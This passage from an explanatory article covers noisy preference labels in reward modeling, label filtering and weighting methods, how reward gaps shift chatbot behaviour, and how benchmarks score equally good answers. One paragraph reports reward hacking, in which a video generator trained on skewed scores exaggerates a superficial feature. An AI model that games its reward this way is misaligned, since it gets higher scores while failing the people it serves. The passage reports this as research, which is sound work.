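Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for labels that conflict with those of similar examples. Their method works on scores for single responses. It matches recorded labels with predictions for responses of similar meaning, using a penalty that rises with the difference in meaning and with the disagreement between label and prediction. It matches only a set fraction of the data, so the labels with the highest penalties go unused. They again simulated the noise by flipping labels in the training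 data. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the average squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset (0.089 to 0.057).

The best fraction to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, but a real project doesn't know its noise rate. Pan and colleagues estimated it for several public datasets with software that flags suspicious labels. The software flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of human preferences. The last two figures are too high to be rates of careless labeling alone. A label can also conflict with similar ones because the responses are close or because the rater has a minority taste, so the method would discard Dee's consistent preferences along with Cal's random clicks.

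### A weight doesn't change the target

A project can give uncertain pairs less weight instead of changing their labels. This makes a pair matter less when it conflicts with others, but it doesn't change which score difference fits that pair best. With a weight of 0.1, the loss on a single vote still keeps falling as the score gap widens, only a tenth as fast. Weighting therefore suits votes that may be careless, while indifference requires a different training target.

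Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, take their weights from a small language model. They train it on 30% of the human labels, let it label the remaining pairs and set

weight = 2 × (sigmoid(m) − 0.5),

where m is the difference between the small model's scores for the winner and the loser. A pair that it predicts at 50% gets no weight, a 60% pair gets 0.2 and a 90% pair gets 0.8.

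Larger chatbots trained this way did better than those trained on human labels for the same pairs, with an average gain of about 5% in how often a separate reward model preferred the trained chatbot's answer to its starting version's. The small model was trained on real labels with no added noise. But the confidence comes from a model that agreed with human choices only about 65% of the time, so it can't show whether a rater was sure. The method also gives almost no weight to pairs that the small model scores as close, so it misses the same information as dropping ties does.

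Huang and colleagues compared their reliability weights with a filter based on raters' stated confidence, using real disagreement in MultiPref. Both versions excluded ties.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate on harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with reliability estimates and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

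Stated confidence helped a little, and modeling the raters helped more. The weight grows with agreement among the raters, counting reliable ones more heavily, but only from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for unanimity. Letting it fall to zero on even splits lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weaker training overall, since the lower weights shrink every update. A project that tries such weights should check that it hasn't just slowed its training.

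None of these weights can replace new judgments on a pair with a hidden difference. If every rater is confident and wrong, the pair gets a high weight.

### How the chatbot uses a wrong gap

When developers train the chatbot to raise its reward scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength called β. For the ideal result of this training, Chen and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

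new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap / β).

Here the odds are how often the chatbot writes A relative to B. If the gap is zero, the chatbot keeps writing A and B in the same proportions as before. This is sensible when the two answers are equally good, and tolerable when users firmly disagree.

If the reward model scores one of two equally good answers even slightly higher, training can make a chatbot strongly favor that answer. Suppose the chatbot starts out writing both equally often, and the reward model scores one 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The chatbot then writes it 88% of the time, so users get less variety without getting better answers.

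Larger invented gaps can also lower quality. Lian and colleagues describe how a reward model may give very high scores to a few good videos that share a superficial feature. A video generator trained on those scores learns to exaggerate the feature and produce less of what people wanted. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. Training the reward model on ties between good videos evens out these scores.

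Carelessness shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, which changes how the chatbot trades one quality against another. Developers can't correct this by lowering β, as they could if every gap shrank by the same proportion. Suppose 99% of attentive raters reject an answer with a serious mistake, and 60% prefer an answer with a small stylistic improvement. If the reward model adds up such gaps, it should take 12 improvements to outweigh the mistake, but with a lapse rate of 20% it takes only seven.

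Pan and colleagues offer some evidence that cleaner labels lead to safer chatbots. They trained chatbots against reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and had an AI judge score the answers on three safety tests. For one chatbot, discarding conflicting labels raised the scores from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. The gains are modest, and we can't tell from them whether compressed gaps were the cause.

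### How tests score equally good answers

Most tests of reward models can't detect score gaps between equally good responses. The original *RewardBench* (2024) marks a model correct when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and every pair has a better response. A model could get every pair right and still score "red" far above "green" as an answer to "Name a color of the rainbow."

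*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 102 prompts called Ties, each with several correct answers. The benchmark score combines two requirements. The model must rate every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" and "green" are correct and "brown" is not, and a model gives them 9, 3 and 2. The order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is much larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to say "red" more strongly than it learned to be correct.

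The table shows some of the strongest models in 2025. LMUnit and Claude judge answers as language models, and the others are reward models.

| Model | All six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 4B) | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best overall score on *RewardBench 2* was well behind on Ties, so a high average doesn't guarantee that a model handles equal answers well. Ties has only 102 prompts, though, so a score around 85 has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for the benchmark covers 188 tested models and does not list it as saturated.

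Researchers still sometimes leave out the ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded it because the study asked judges to pick the best of four responses, which makes no sense when several are correct. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes ties as one of the six abilities the benchmark covers.

Test designers also have to decide how to score pairs that the model itself rates as a tie. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of video reward models, notes that published benchmarks usually leave these pairs out of the accuracy figure. VisionReward, one of the models tested, rated 21% of pairs as ties. It ranked seventh when those counted as errors and second when they were left out. Leaving ties out lets a model improve its score by avoiding difficult pairs, but counting every tie as an error lowers its score even when the two videos are equally good. A fair test needs both difficult pairs and equal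 ones, with human judgments to tell them apart.

The Ties prompts provide a small part of that. They ask simple questions whose correct answers are easy to list, so a model could score perfectly on them and still give very different scores to the long and short answers about the necklace.
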